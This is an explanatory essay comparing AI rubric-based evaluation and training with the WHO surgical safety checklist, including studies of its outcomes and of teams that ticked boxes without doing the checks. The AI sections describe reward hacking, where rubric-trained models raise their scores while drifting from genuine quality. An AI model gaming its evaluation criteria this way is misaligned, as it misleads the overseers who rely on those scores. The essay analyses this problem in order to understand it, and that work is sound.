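# When criterion checklists produce compliance without substance in AI evaluation

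## Criterion checklists and the gap between meeting criteria and doing well

A criterion checklist is a list of separate yes-or-no requirements for judging a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with such lists, and surgical teams run through them before an operation. AI developers use them to measure how good a language model's answers are and, since about late 2024, to train the model to give better ones. Checklists are attractive because specific requirements are easier to check than overall quality. Good medical advice, for example, is hard to define, and two doctors may disagree about it, but almost anyone can check whether an answer tells a person to call an ambulance. However, an answer can meet nearly every criterion and still be bad advice, and such answers may become more common once people or training procedures start aiming to meet the criteria.

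### Criteria, rubrics and judges

A criterion is a single stated requirement that a piece of work either meets or does not. A checklist is a list of criteria or steps, each marked yes or no. A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring, often weighted so that some count more than others. The word "rubric" comes from education, where graders have long used both holistic scoring, which gives the whole essay one mark, and analytic scoring, which marks the argument, evidence, grammar and so on separately and then combines the marks.

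In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics in AI, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add a finer-grained type that they call atomic. Each criterion is a single proposition, and the grader decides whether it is true, not to what degree. Most AI rubrics now take this yes-or-no form. The grader is usually another language model, which researchers call the judge or, in some papers, the verifier, but it can also be a person.

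An AI rubric is often written for a single prompt, meaning one question or request from a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, reprints a typical example. A museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period, and the rubric lists ten criteria for the answer. A judge can check some of them by counting, such as whether the answer lists exactly five artifacts. Others require a yes or no on a matter of degree, such as whether the language is engaging enough to stimulate curiosity. None of the ten mentions obscurity, so an answer listing five of the most famous objects in the world could earn full marks if their origins are mysterious enough.

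Writing a new list for every prompt takes experts a long time, so developers often have a language model write the lists as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer for each.

### From ticks to a number

The usual way to turn ticks into a score is a weighted sum: add the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and divide by the total weight. In the notation of Gunjal and colleagues, for a rubric with $k$ criteria,

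$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. With positive weights the score runs from 0 to 1. Dividing by the total makes prompts comparable even when one has seven criteria and another has twenty.

Suppose a 55-year-old man tells a chatbot that he gets a tight pain in his chest after exercise, and that it started again half an hour ago and this time has not gone away. The rubric below and the answer it scores are both invented.

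| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to seek emergency care | 5 | No | 0 |
| Names a heart problem as a possible cause | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating, or pain in the arm or jaw | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Advises against exercise until a doctor has examined him | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Total | 20 | | 15 |

The answer scores 15/20, or 0.75. It is informative and clear, but it leaves a man who may be having a heart attack sitting at home. A reply of only "Call an ambulance now" would meet the first and last criteria and score 7/20, or 0.35. The judge marked every criterion correctly, and every criterion is sensible. The problem is that a point for plain language counts as much as a point for saving the man's life, so an answer can make up for losing the second kind by earning enough of the first.

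Developers try to mark which criteria matter most. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 in a weighted sum. The instructions for one model that writes science rubrics, reprinted by Lambert, define an Essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response". But in Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum, an answer that misses an Essential criterion loses only that criterion's weight.

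Pitfalls, which are common mistakes, need slightly different arithmetic when they carry negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer that avoids a mistake earns the absolute value of that mistake's weight, and the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. An answer can therefore earn points for avoiding errors it was never close to making.

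Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and having it return a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of summing scores for each criterion. This removes the fixed weights but hides how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the standard example of a rubric-based test. It contains 5,000 conversations about health between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. *Medmarks* (2026), a later collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, attention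 to context and instruction following. A language model generated most of the conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed.

One HealthBench subset of 3,671 conversations uses 34 criteria validated by several physicians, which cover critical behaviours such as advising people to seek emergency care. According to the survey, leading models had doubled their average score within a year, but their performance dropped by a third in the worst case and their handling of emergencies stayed unreliable. Newer models have since replaced those 2025 models, but the results show the same problem as the chest-pain example on a larger scale, because a good average hid a weakness in emergencies.

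### Training on the score

Unlike benchmarking, reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model. The model produces answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to raise that number. For language models, the reward at first came mostly from a separate model trained on people's choices between answers to predict which ones they would prefer. In a newer method, used for mathematics and programming, a computer checks the final result to determine the reward. Most questions people ask can't be checked this way. Rubrics provided what Lambert calls "nearly-verifiable criteria" for these questions, and the weighted sum became the reward.

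The most common procedure in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) For each prompt, the model writes a group of different answers. Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The judge scores each one, and the algorithm compares every score with the average of its group:

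$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale. Training makes the wording of answer $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods needed a second trained network to estimate the expected score, and *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the group average replaces it.

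Suppose a model gives four answers to the man with chest pain. The informative answer from the table scores 0.75, and "Call an ambulance now" scores 0.35. The other two are vaguer, don't mention emergency care, and score 0.50 and 0.40. The average is 0.50, so training makes the informative answer more likely because it scores 0.25 above average. Training discourages the ambulance answer most, because it scores 0.15 below average, even though it is the only answer that would have got the man to hospital.

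If one of the four answers had met all five criteria, it would have scored 1 and training would have favoured it over the others, as intended. But GRPO can only choose among answers the model happens to write. *DeepSeekMath* gives some evidence of how much this matters. After training, the model's most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was correct more often, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct did not rise. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the model favour correct answers it could already produce. They also noted that algorithms of this kind rely completely on the reward, although even a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps had about 20% of its labels wrong.

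Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's reward but moves the model away from the quality the reward was supposed to measure. With rubrics, this can happen because the judge ticks criteria that the answer does not meet. It can also happen when the judge marks every criterion correctly, if the rubric leaves out something important or gives it too little weight in the total score. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that however detailed a rubric is, its score remains a stand-in for quality, and the model learns to pass the rubric as that particular judge applies it.

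The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes open research, gives Marilyn Strathern's popular 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is a little too strong for rubrics, since Gunjal and colleagues got better medical answers by training on them. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) has a version that fits better, in which a metric may help improve a system up to a point, after which optimizing for it further does nothing or does harm.

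### The surgical checklist

*Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in Washington on 25 June 2008, as part of a campaign against avoidable deaths in surgery. The one-page checklist has 19 items, which surgical teams go through during three pauses. It has been around long enough for researchers to study how teams use it.

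The first pause, Sign In, comes before the anaesthetic. A coordinator, often a nurse, confirms the patient's identity, the operation, the site and the patient's consent, and checks that the surgeon has marked the site where that applies. The anaesthetist confirms that the equipment and drugs are ready, and they go over allergies, breathing difficulties and the risk of heavy blood loss. The second, Time Out, comes before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, the team agrees on the patient's identity and the incision site, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what worries them about the case. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the last 60 minutes. At Sign Out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud the name of the procedure, the instrument, sponge and needle counts, any specimen labels and any equipment faults.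 The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

WHO (2009) credits the surgical checklist with significant reductions in deaths and complications. The checklist looks much like an AI rubric, but the instructions for using it are quite different. Under the implementation manual (WHO, 2009), people should speak every check aloud to the colleague concerned. According to a line at the foot of the page, the list "is not intended to be comprehensive" and hospitals are encouraged to add to it. The checklist has no weights or total score. If the team has not dealt with even one of the 19 steps, the coordinator can and should keep the operation from moving to the next phase.

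### Reminder, record and score

People can use the same checklist as a reminder, a record, or a score to maximize. A surgical team that reads it aloud before operating uses it as a reminder. It helps the team notice what they have forgotten, and they gain nothing by answering falsely. A hospital that files the completed form for an inspector uses it as a record, so a tick is useful to the hospital whether or not anyone did the check. A developer who trains a model on a rubric uses it as a score, and training favours answers that get more ticks, regardless of how they get them.

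Record-keeping can fail through ritual compliance, in which people complete a required procedure for the record without doing the work it stands for. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes a nurse in one African hospital who filled in the form while barely speaking to anyone. Researchers therefore distinguish recorded compliance, the share of cases in which the form records the checklist as done, from fidelity, the extent to which an observer sees the team carry out the checks as intended.

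Ritual compliance and reward hacking both produce completed checklists that overstate the quality of the work, but they come about differently. A nurse filling in a surgical checklist knows whether the team did the checks, and may tick the boxes anyway, perhaps because of haste or an inspection. A model in training can learn to reward hack without any such motive, because GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely whether they scored well by being good or by fitting the checklist. A checklist that works well when a surgeon reads it aloud may therefore work badly when an inspector uses it to assess compliance, and worse still as a training reward. Evidence is needed to establish how much each of these things happens and under what conditions. The evidence from surgery is mostly about reminders and records, while the evidence from AI is mostly about scores.

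## What the WHO surgical checklist did to deaths and complications

Surgery is a good place to test a checklist because hospitals record deaths separately from checklist completion, and ticking a box for a step nobody did won't lower the death rate. Since 2009, researchers in several countries have compared deaths and complications with and without the WHO checklist. Their results range from a near-halving of deaths to no clear change.

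### The first study, in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared outcomes for 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist with outcomes for 3,955 patients afterwards. The study covered one hospital each in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. All the patients were at least 16, and none was having heart surgery. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

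The hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a larger effort. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, a full-time data collector and management support. The researchers told each investigator where that hospital's care was falling short, and staff then learned about the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics, because delays were common on the wards. Across all eight, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which could explain part of the fall in infections.

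Teams following the listed steps more often can't explain all of the improvement, though. Haynes and colleagues tracked six steps, including the antibiotics, the sponge count and the spoken confirmation of the patient's identity. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. But at one hospital the figure was 94% in both periods, and complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have made the difference, but the researchers could not measure how often those took place, and the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

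It is hard to tell these apart with a before-and-after study, because anything else that changes between the two periods can also affect the results. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year so that gradual improvements in surgery would have little effect. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know someone is studying them. The improvement was no different when a data collector was in the operating room, but that only rules out an effect from the observer's presence, since the hospitals still knew they were part of a study.

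The number of deaths was also small, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It fell clearly at the four in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Complications fell clearly in both groups.

### Ontario

Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals across the province adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare 109,341 operations before adoption with 106,370 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. The study left out the three months on either side of each hospital's starting date, so for a hospital that began on 1 July, it compared January to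 March with October to December.

After adjustment for differences in the patients and their operations, deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 1.03. For rare events, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, so effects ranging from about a 20% cut in deaths to a 3% rise fit the data reasonably well. The fall is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1, but even a 20% cut would be much smaller than the near-halving found in 2009. For complications, the odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.03.

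Some outcomes improved and others worsened. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, while blood clots in the deep veins rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. With so many outcomes compared, a few are likely to change by chance. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. After adopting the checklist, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

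A second Ontario study, *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016), compared 14,458 operations on children in the year to September 2009 with 14,314 in the year to September 2011, at 116 hospitals. It excluded newborns, heart surgery and transplants. The share of children who died or had a complication was 4.08% before the checklist and 4.12% after, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 and an interval of 0.90 to 1.14. Only one child died across both years, so the study can't show whether the checklist affected deaths. Its results make a reduction in complications of much more than 10% unlikely.

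### Norway's stepped-wedge trial

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial, at two Norwegian hospitals. In this kind of trial every group eventually gets the treatment, but the groups start at different times and in random order. The groups were five surgical specialties. For the first three months, none of them used the checklist. Then orthopaedics, heart and chest surgery, and neurosurgery started one after another at the first hospital, followed by general surgery and urology at the second, with three to four weeks between starts.

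Suppose staff at both hospitals had begun washing their hands more carefully in the fifth month, and infections had fallen everywhere. In a before-and-after study that introduced the checklist that month, the checklist would look responsible. In a stepped wedge, infections would also fall among the specialties still waiting for the checklist, so the researchers could see that something else was responsible. The random order also keeps the keenest specialties from choosing to go first. However, the design can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of anything introduced with it, such as training or extra attention from colleagues.

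Complications fell from 19.9% of the 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5% of the 2,263 in which the team completed all three parts. Patients also went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of that fall came from the smaller hospital, where the death rate dropped from 1.9% to 0.2%.

The 11.5% complication rate excludes 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist. This exclusion accounts for little of the improvement, since Haugen and colleagues reported a rate of 12.4% for all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced. Excluding those operations could make the checklist look more effective than it is, because teams may tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die or have complications anyway.

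The groups also differed in specialty. Orthopaedics made up 33% of the operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it, and orthopaedic patients have far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Adjusting for specialty and other differences barely changed the result. The odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist, although the checklist group in this calculation included only operations with a complete checklist. A more serious weakness is that the trial randomized only five specialties. The analysis did not account for similarities between patients in the same specialty, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the reported intervals suggest. Even so, this is the best evidence that the checklist can reduce complications in a rich country.

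### South Carolina and Scotland

Two later studies reported large falls in deaths across whole programmes. Both came up in a 2019 *BMJ* debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, in which David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that it was, and Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande disagreed. Gawande, a surgeon, led the checklist's development, and he and Haynes co-wrote the 2009 study.

In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme that gave them coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. Haynes and others reported in 2017 that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed it, while the state's other hospitals had no such fall. Urbach and Dimick objected that deaths in the state as a whole did not change significantly, and that hospitals that finish a demanding programme differ in many ways from those that don't. They may have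 better managers, for example, and might have improved without a checklist. Haynes and Gawande replied that they did not disagree with the charge that such studies simply identify "improvers", but that even motivated teams need tools.

In Scotland the checklist was part of a national safety programme. Ramsay and others reported in 2019 that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during the programme, and Haynes and Gawande pointed out that patients admitted without surgery had no such improvement. That makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Jason Leitch, a clinical director in Scotland's health service, told Global News in 2014 that Scotland was using a set of interventions that included checklists.

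### Different starting points

The hospitals in these studies started from very different rates of death and complications.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight cities | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway, all operations | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
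| O'Leary and colleagues, Ontario children | 1 child | 0 children | 4.08% | 4.12% |

Ontario's rates of death and complications before the checklist were lower than those in the eight cities after they adopted it. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not reduce major complications further where they are already uncommon. Many of the checklist's steps were already routine in Canada, so there may have been few omissions left to correct.

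This is plausible, but the table exaggerates the differences. The Norwegian trial counted minor complications, such as urinary infections, which Haynes and colleagues left out. At the eight hospitals, trained data collectors looked for complications, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which miss some. About 60% of the operations in the main Ontario study were day surgery, where deaths are rare.

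### The dispute over Ontario

People who had worked on checklists or promoted them immediately objected to the Ontario result. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. According to MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Leape thought the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used", and that an effect within three months was unlikely even if it had been. Gawande also questioned the timing, telling Global News that nobody would judge a new seatbelt rule after three months.

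The timing objection is weak. Haynes and colleagues began collecting their results in the first week of checklist use and found a large fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods in Ontario and got similar results. The study of children covered a full year, starting 12 months after the province required the checklist. But Ontario's hospitals may still have needed more preparation. In a reply on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, Gawande cited a Dutch trial of SURPASS, a longer checklist, in which deaths fell by 47% compared with controls after almost a year of work to introduce it.

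Gawande also complained in that reply that the Ontario study was too small. It covered more than 200,000 operations, but deaths were rare. Herigon (2014) calculated that the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall in deaths as small as the one it observed, when researchers usually aim for at least 80%. By the same calculation, it would almost certainly have detected a halving. So Gawande was right that the study can't rule out a modest benefit, but Urbach and colleagues were also right that its size can't explain why it didn't repeat the 2009 result.

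In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor, Leitch and two other colleagues misread the Ontario study's P value of 0.07 for the fall in deaths. They took it to mean 93% confidence that about 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist, but a P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect. They also dismissed the Ontario study as uncontrolled and praised the WHO study, which Taylor and one of the other colleagues had worked on, as controlled. Both studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist.

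Taylor and colleagues made a better argument, that low-risk operations might hide a benefit to the sickest patients. But Urbach and colleagues had looked at higher-risk patients separately. The death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among inpatients and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. These relative falls of 8 to 9% were about the same as for all patients, and neither was statistically significant.

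Ontario's results also compare better with Scotland's than they first appear to. Taylor and colleagues report that Scottish surgical deaths had been flat for three years, then fell by an average of 0.06% a year (presumably percentage points) for three years after the checklist was fully in place. Ontario's rate fell by 0.06 percentage points between two periods about nine months apart. Scotland's record is more convincing because the fall continued for three years, whereas a single drop of that size in Ontario could be chance or part of an existing trend.

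That leaves Leape's main objection, that the teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that, but nobody audited these figures. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes Leape's view that when a checklist is compulsory, whoever fills in the form "will ensure that all boxes are ticked". Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, said that some surgeons there had needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. Studies elsewhere have also found that teams completed much less of the checklist than their records showed.

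Some evidence counts against this explanation. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also found no greater benefit at hospitals that adopted it early, which they reasoned were probably more enthusiastic. Neither fact shows what happened in the operating rooms, because a hospital can count a single lecture as an educational programme, and early adoption is only a rough guide to enthusiasm.

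Urbach and colleagues replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that critics mostly assumed poor implementation, and few considered that the checklist might not work. They doubted the early results because the evidence on each listed step indicated that the steps could not halve deaths, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. In an interview with AHRQ, a US government agency for research on healthcare quality, Leape said that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists and that he had first thought something must be wrong with the Ontario study.

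Blaming a checklist's disappointing results on bad implementation is risky, because people can excuse any failure this way if they judge implementation by whether deaths fell. To test the explanation, someone has to measure how teams use the checklist without knowing how their patients fared, and nobody did this in Ontario. Sceptics can make the same mistake by attributing every good result to the Hawthorne effect or unusually capable hospitals.

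The two sides disagree less about policy. Leape thought that governments shouldn't mandate the checklist yet, and Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep using it because it improves teamwork and gives nurses a bigger role. Even if Leape is right, the Ontario study shows what happened when a government required a checklist and let hospitals report on themselves. Urbach and colleagues overstated their case when they concluded that checklists "did not result in improved patient outcomes", since their data could not exclude a worthwhile fall in deaths.

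### What the meta-analyses add

*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses specifically on the WHO checklist, each pooling the results of several studies. All three found fewer deaths and complications with the checklist. For deaths, Bergs and others estimated a risk ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.60 to 0.98), and White and others estimated the same ratio (interval 0.67 to 0.89). Abbott and others combined 11 studies and found an odds ratio of 0.75 (interval 0.62 to 0.92). The estimates for complications ranged from 0.56 to 0.73.

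These figures suggest that the checklist cuts deaths by about a quarter, which is around half the reduction in the 2009 study and slightly above the Ontario interval. A true reduction of between 11% and 20% would fit the Ontario results and all three meta-analyses. But there may be no single true effect, because in the analysis by Abbott and others, nearly 90% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would explain. The average may therefore not predict the effect at any particular hospital.

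González Mariño rated confidence in all three meta-analyses as "critically low" using AMSTAR 2, a standard tool for judging the quality of reviews. The meta-analyses had flaws in how they combined the studies and dealt with publication bias. Publication bias matters here because thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, so some were bound to see deaths fall by luck, and those hospitals had more reason to publish than hospitals that saw no improvement. Most of the studies were also observational, so a precise average could still be wrong if many of them shared the same bias. The rating applies to the reviews and doesn't show that the checklist fails. González Mariño thinks new randomized trials are inadvisable because so many countries already use the checklist.

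### The childbirth checklist

The BetterBirth trial, which tested a different WHO checklist, offers a better test of the poor-implementation argument because the researchers measured what staff did as well as what happened to patients. Gawande's team began the trial in 2014 in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. *Siddhartha Mukherjee on checklists* (2018), which quotes an article by Mukherjee, a physician, describes how the team chose 60 matched pairs of birth facilities and drew up a 28-item checklist. The items included washing hands, having a clean towel and sterile scissors ready, and taking the baby's temperature after delivery. One facility in each pair received the checklist and eight months of intensive coaching, and the other carried on as usual.

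Semrau and others published the results in 2017. Birth attendants at the coached facilities carried out more of the listed practices than those at the other facilities, but deaths did not fall. *From the Editor*, which summarizes Mukherjee's article, describes the outcome as a failure of the checklist.

Poor implementation is a much weaker explanation here than in Ontario, because the coaching was intensive and changed how the attendants worked. They still did not do all of the listed practices, so it is possible that doing more of them would have saved lives. But the practices may not have been what most often decided whether a mother or baby survived, in which case a facility could do more of them, and tick the boxes honestly, without saving more lives. Clean hands and sterile scissors prevent some infections, but a woman who is bleeding heavily may need a transfusion or an operation that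 a small facility can't provide.

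## Why a ticked surgical checklist may not have been carried out

Nobody checked whether Ontario's surgical teams used the checklist as their hospitals reported. Researchers elsewhere have watched or recorded operations to compare what teams did with hospitals' records, and usually found that teams had skipped many of the checks marked as done.

### Use, completeness and fidelity

*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* divides compliance into use, completeness and fidelity. Use is whether the team used the checklist at all, and completeness is how many of its items they went through. Fidelity also requires doing the checks at the right time and in communication with the whole team, and ticking an item only after someone has checked it.

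A hospital can have high checklist compliance but low completeness. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a European study of gynaecological surgery in which compliance averaged 93% and completeness only 22%.

The counting rule can also change the measured compliance rate. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected records of 8,622 operations from 12 hospitals. They counted a section of the checklist as applied if staff had completed at least one item, which gave an average of 91%. Counting only the sections that hospitals recorded as fully applied lowers this to 81%. The hospitals gathered the data themselves, and their checklists ranged from 18 to 50 items.

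All-or-nothing counting, by contrast, can understate how much of a checklist staff carried out. Sepúlveda Plata, López Romero and González (2021), in *Cumplimiento de la lista de verificación de seguridad de la cirugía*, watched 45 staff members use a 42-item checklist at a Colombian hospital. An item counted only if the person running the checklist asked the question properly, spoke with the patient and colleagues, confirmed the work was done and then filled in the box. Only six checklists met this standard on every item, so the researchers reported 13% compliance. But the average checklist met it on about 38 of the 42 items, or 90%.

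### What observers saw in three hospitals

*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* draws on 112 hours of observation in operating theatres at two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa, and on interviews with 39 staff. In the British hospitals, teams used the checklist in every operation observed and filled in the forms completely, but were less consistent in carrying out the checks as intended. They often did the Sign In together with the Time Out, when the patient was already unconscious and could no longer confirm anything. After one operation, the anaesthetist remembered the Sign Out only once the surgeon had left.

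The nurse who filled in the form almost in silence worked at the African hospital. On another occasion, the completed form recorded the specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient. Teams there never introduced themselves, but the nurses always ticked the box for introductions. They also always ticked that the surgeon had marked the operation site, although the hospital had no surgical markers.

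A nurse can't fix a missing marker by being more careful. The hospital also had too few pulse oximeters, the devices that monitor oxygen in a patient's blood. One anaesthetist said many patients would die if staff refused to operate without one. In such a hospital, stopping operations when a checklist item can't be done could harm patients, but if operations go ahead anyway, nurses have to either leave the box blank or tick it falsely.

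The researchers' presence changed how the African teams used the checklist. They used it in few operations at first and in all of them by the last two days, but the forms became no more complete. Being watched seems to have made people use the form without making them work through it. The study covered only three hospitals, with a few days in each British one, so it is better evidence of how checks go wrong than of how often they do.

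### Records compared with recordings

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ticked checklists with video and sound recordings of 45 operations in one gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen. The local checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked on a computer screen. The researchers counted an item as done if someone said it aloud at the right time. On average, the nurses had ticked 89% of the items, but the teams had done only 47%. For the Time Out, which had eight items and usually took about 40 seconds, the figures were 95% and 47%.

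Part of this gap comes from the definition. An anaesthetist who checked the equipment silently, or before the patient arrived, did the work but got no credit for it. But the Sign Out is a discussion, which can't be held silently, and the records showed one in 93% of operations, against 80% on video. The Sign In records are also hard to believe. In 31 of the 45 operations the nurse had ticked more than 65% of the Sign In items, while no team was seen on video completing more than 60%. Everyone had agreed to the recording, so the teams were probably more careful than usual.

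Larger studies have found similar results. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations observed at five British hospitals. Teams attempted a Time Out in 257 operations but shared all the required information in only 141, or 48% of the total. The hospitals' own audits recorded 95% checklist use, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015). The share of operations with a Time Out ranged from 42% at one hospital to 100% at another, but surgical specialty made no clear difference. This suggests that how a hospital is run matters more than the type of surgery.

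*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) reports a similar gap at a specialist children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the part of the checklist before the first cut every time. According to Biffl and colleagues' summary of the results, teams did most of the items differently from how the checklist intended, or not at all. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a smaller gap at another US hospital, which had reported 97.6% compliance. Sound recordings showed that teams had precisely followed the checklist 73.6% of the time.

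The problem has persisted as the checklist has become familiar. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss a new study by Rennie and others of 212 blood vessel operations in Belgium. Video again showed that teams did less of the Time Out than they reported, and Rennie and others suggest that habit may have turned the checklist into box-ticking for administrators. Turley and Brindle add that in an ordinary audit, the person reporting compliance is on the team and may face pressure to report good figures.

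Records can also leave out work that staff did. At the Colombian hospital, staff sometimes gave antibiotics or asked about fasting without writing down the times. They also made mistakes with no obvious motive, such as recording allergies for patients who had just said they had none. The Nepalese audit, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, counted a missing form as non-compliance, even though a nurse may have misfiled it. Hospitals' compliance figures are usually too high, but because of these omissions and mistakes, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them.

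### Which checks teams skip

More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they used a surgical checklist. Biffl and colleagues then had staff at ten hospitals observe 854 operations without their colleagues knowing. Before the first cut, teams did some checks almost every time and others rarely.

| Check | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Correct patient and procedure | 95–99% |
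| Site of the operation, where relevant | 91% |
| Prevention of blood clots | 65% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Essential scans on display | 36% |
| Team introductions | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 19% |
| Expected length of the operation | 16% |

A nurse can start the check of the patient's name, which takes only a few words, but most of the checks near the bottom need a surgeon or an anaesthetist to tell the others something. Checks that nurses led, such as this one, varied little between surgical specialties, while many of those left to surgeons varied a lot. The observers thought that doctors took an active part only 71% of the time.

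Staff may skip checks that seem too obvious to bother with. Biffl and colleagues suggest that people who work together every week see no need for introductions, and that blood loss may seem irrelevant before a routine hernia repair. They had not recorded how complex the operations were, so they couldn't test this. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, a British anaesthetist refused to give his name because everyone already knew him. Another defended the checklist because, although staff do most of these things anyway, someone occasionally forgets to check which leg to operate on. Some staff at all three hospitals in the study thought such mistakes could not happen there. But surgeons at one of the British hospitals had already operated on the wrong site, and surgeons at the African hospital had performed major operations on the wrong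 patients.

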